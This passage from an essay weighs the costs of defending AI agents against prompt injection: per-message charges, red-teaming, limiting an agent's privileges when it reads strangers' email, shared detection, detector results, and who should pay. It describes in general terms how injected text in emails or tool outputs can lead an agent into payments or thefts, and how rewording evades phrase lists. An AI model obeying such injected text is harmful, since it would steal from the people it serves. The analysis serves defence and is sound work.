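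Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run, and that the price of sending spam could rise to a tenth of a cent per email. The puzzles would therefore have to limit each computer to fewer than 1,000 emails a day to keep it from covering its running costs, or fewer than 2,000 if the spammer also wanted $1 a day in wages.

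They used the limit of 2,000, which means that each puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds.

The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, so the limit was 33 times normal use. But spammers would buy fast machines, which could solve even the fairest puzzles about four times as quickly as slow ones. That reduces the margin to about eightfold.

Spammers could also steal the computation. If they controlled a million hijacked computers, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would require puzzles that take almost six minutes, which would limit each computer to 250 emails a day. That limit is only about four times the average legitimate use. Records from a large British internet provider showed that the two limits would stop 0.6% to 1.6% of customers from sending their usual daily email. Because many people switch on their computers only briefly, the limits can also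 be counted by the hour, and they would then affect 5% to 13% of customers.

Clayton repeated the objection in a 2018 message quoted in Horsfall's *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018). Clayton argued that spammers have more computers than honest senders, so the puzzles only "freeze out low profit-margin spam".

The objection is even stronger for valuable attacks on agents. In the illustrative case, a message would have to cost almost $100, which no honest sender would pay. A charge could still deter small thefts from well-defended agents. If a success is worth $3 and only one attempt in 1,000 works, a charge of a third of a cent per message makes the attack unprofitable, and someone who sends 60 messages a day would pay 20 cents a day. The charge would have to be in money rather than computation, because an attacker with hijacked computers doesn't pay for computation.

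### Where the next dollar should go

One view is that defenders should spend on continuous automated red-teaming, as OpenAI does with its attacking models. The cost accounts support this for developers, because one repair protects every customer and adds nothing to the cost of each message. Red-teaming is also a form of attack, so extra computing may improve it, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on the hacking puzzles. A firm that rents a closed model benefits less from red-teaming because it can't retrain the model to fix the weaknesses it finds, but it can still tighten the agent's permissions in response.

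David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues instead that because prompt injection may never go away, firms should reduce both its likelihood and its impact. Where they can't tolerate the remaining risk, they shouldn't use a language model. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, and passes on the rule that when an agent reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't make payments, whatever the email said.

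Removing unnecessary access is probably the best use of a firm's next dollar when its agent has more access than it needs, because it costs little and works against attacks that nobody has discovered yet. The case is weaker once the firm has removed the obvious excess, because further limits start to block useful work. The rule about strangers' emails would also stop an agent from paying a new supplier's invoice, which may be the task the firm bought the agent to do. Progent's results show how much useful work can be lost when the limits are too tight or a model has to write new ones for every task.

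A third view is that firms should share detection, since a firm that sees ten attacks a year learns little from its own traffic. A thousand such firms would together see 10,000. Sharing would work well against today's crude injections, because most come from a few dozen templates and checking messages against a list of them is cheap. But David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways.

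Sharing attack texts may also improve detectors less than hoped. PIGuard's training data included 53 of 62 attacks from one public collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu put the attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. The best detector in Liu's agent tests had trained on inputs similar to what agents actually read. Firms may therefore have to share whole messages, including customers' private information, and removing that information would add to the cost.

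For most firms, limiting access should come before buying more detection. For a developer with many customers, red-teaming and quick repairs are probably worth more. Shared detection is most useful for speeding up those repairs, with firms reporting new attacks to the developer whose model they all use.

### Who should pay

The developer should pay for robustness training and repairs to the model, because nobody else can buy them efficiently. Suppose retraining costs $1 million and cuts the success rate in the illustrative attack from 5% to 0.5%. The retraining would prevent 2,250 thefts worth $4.5 million, or $90 for each of the 50,000 agents. No single owner would spend $1 million to save $90, but the developer could recover the cost by adding $20 to each owner's bill.

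The firm that deploys the agent should pay for permission limits, monitoring and confirmation screens, because the developer doesn't know that a particular firm never pays more than $5,000 to a supplier, or that its agent has no reason to delete files. David C similarly expects the people who design, build and run a system to manage the risk that remains. A firm may have too little reason to pay for these protections if its customers bear the losses, so it should have to refund customers for losses that reasonable limits would have prevented.

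Users have the least information and control, and they already spend time responding whenever an agent asks for approval. It is reasonable to ask them to check a large payment to a stranger, but less reasonable to make them responsible for noticing an injection in a web page they never saw. A user who deliberately raises a spending limit after a clear warning has a weaker claim to a refund.

A firm that runs its own agent on an open-weight model may have to pay for nearly all of its defence. It saves on fees, but no developer can update its copy automatically, so it should budget for testing and installing repairs. A firm that rents a closed model pays for that work as part of its subscription.
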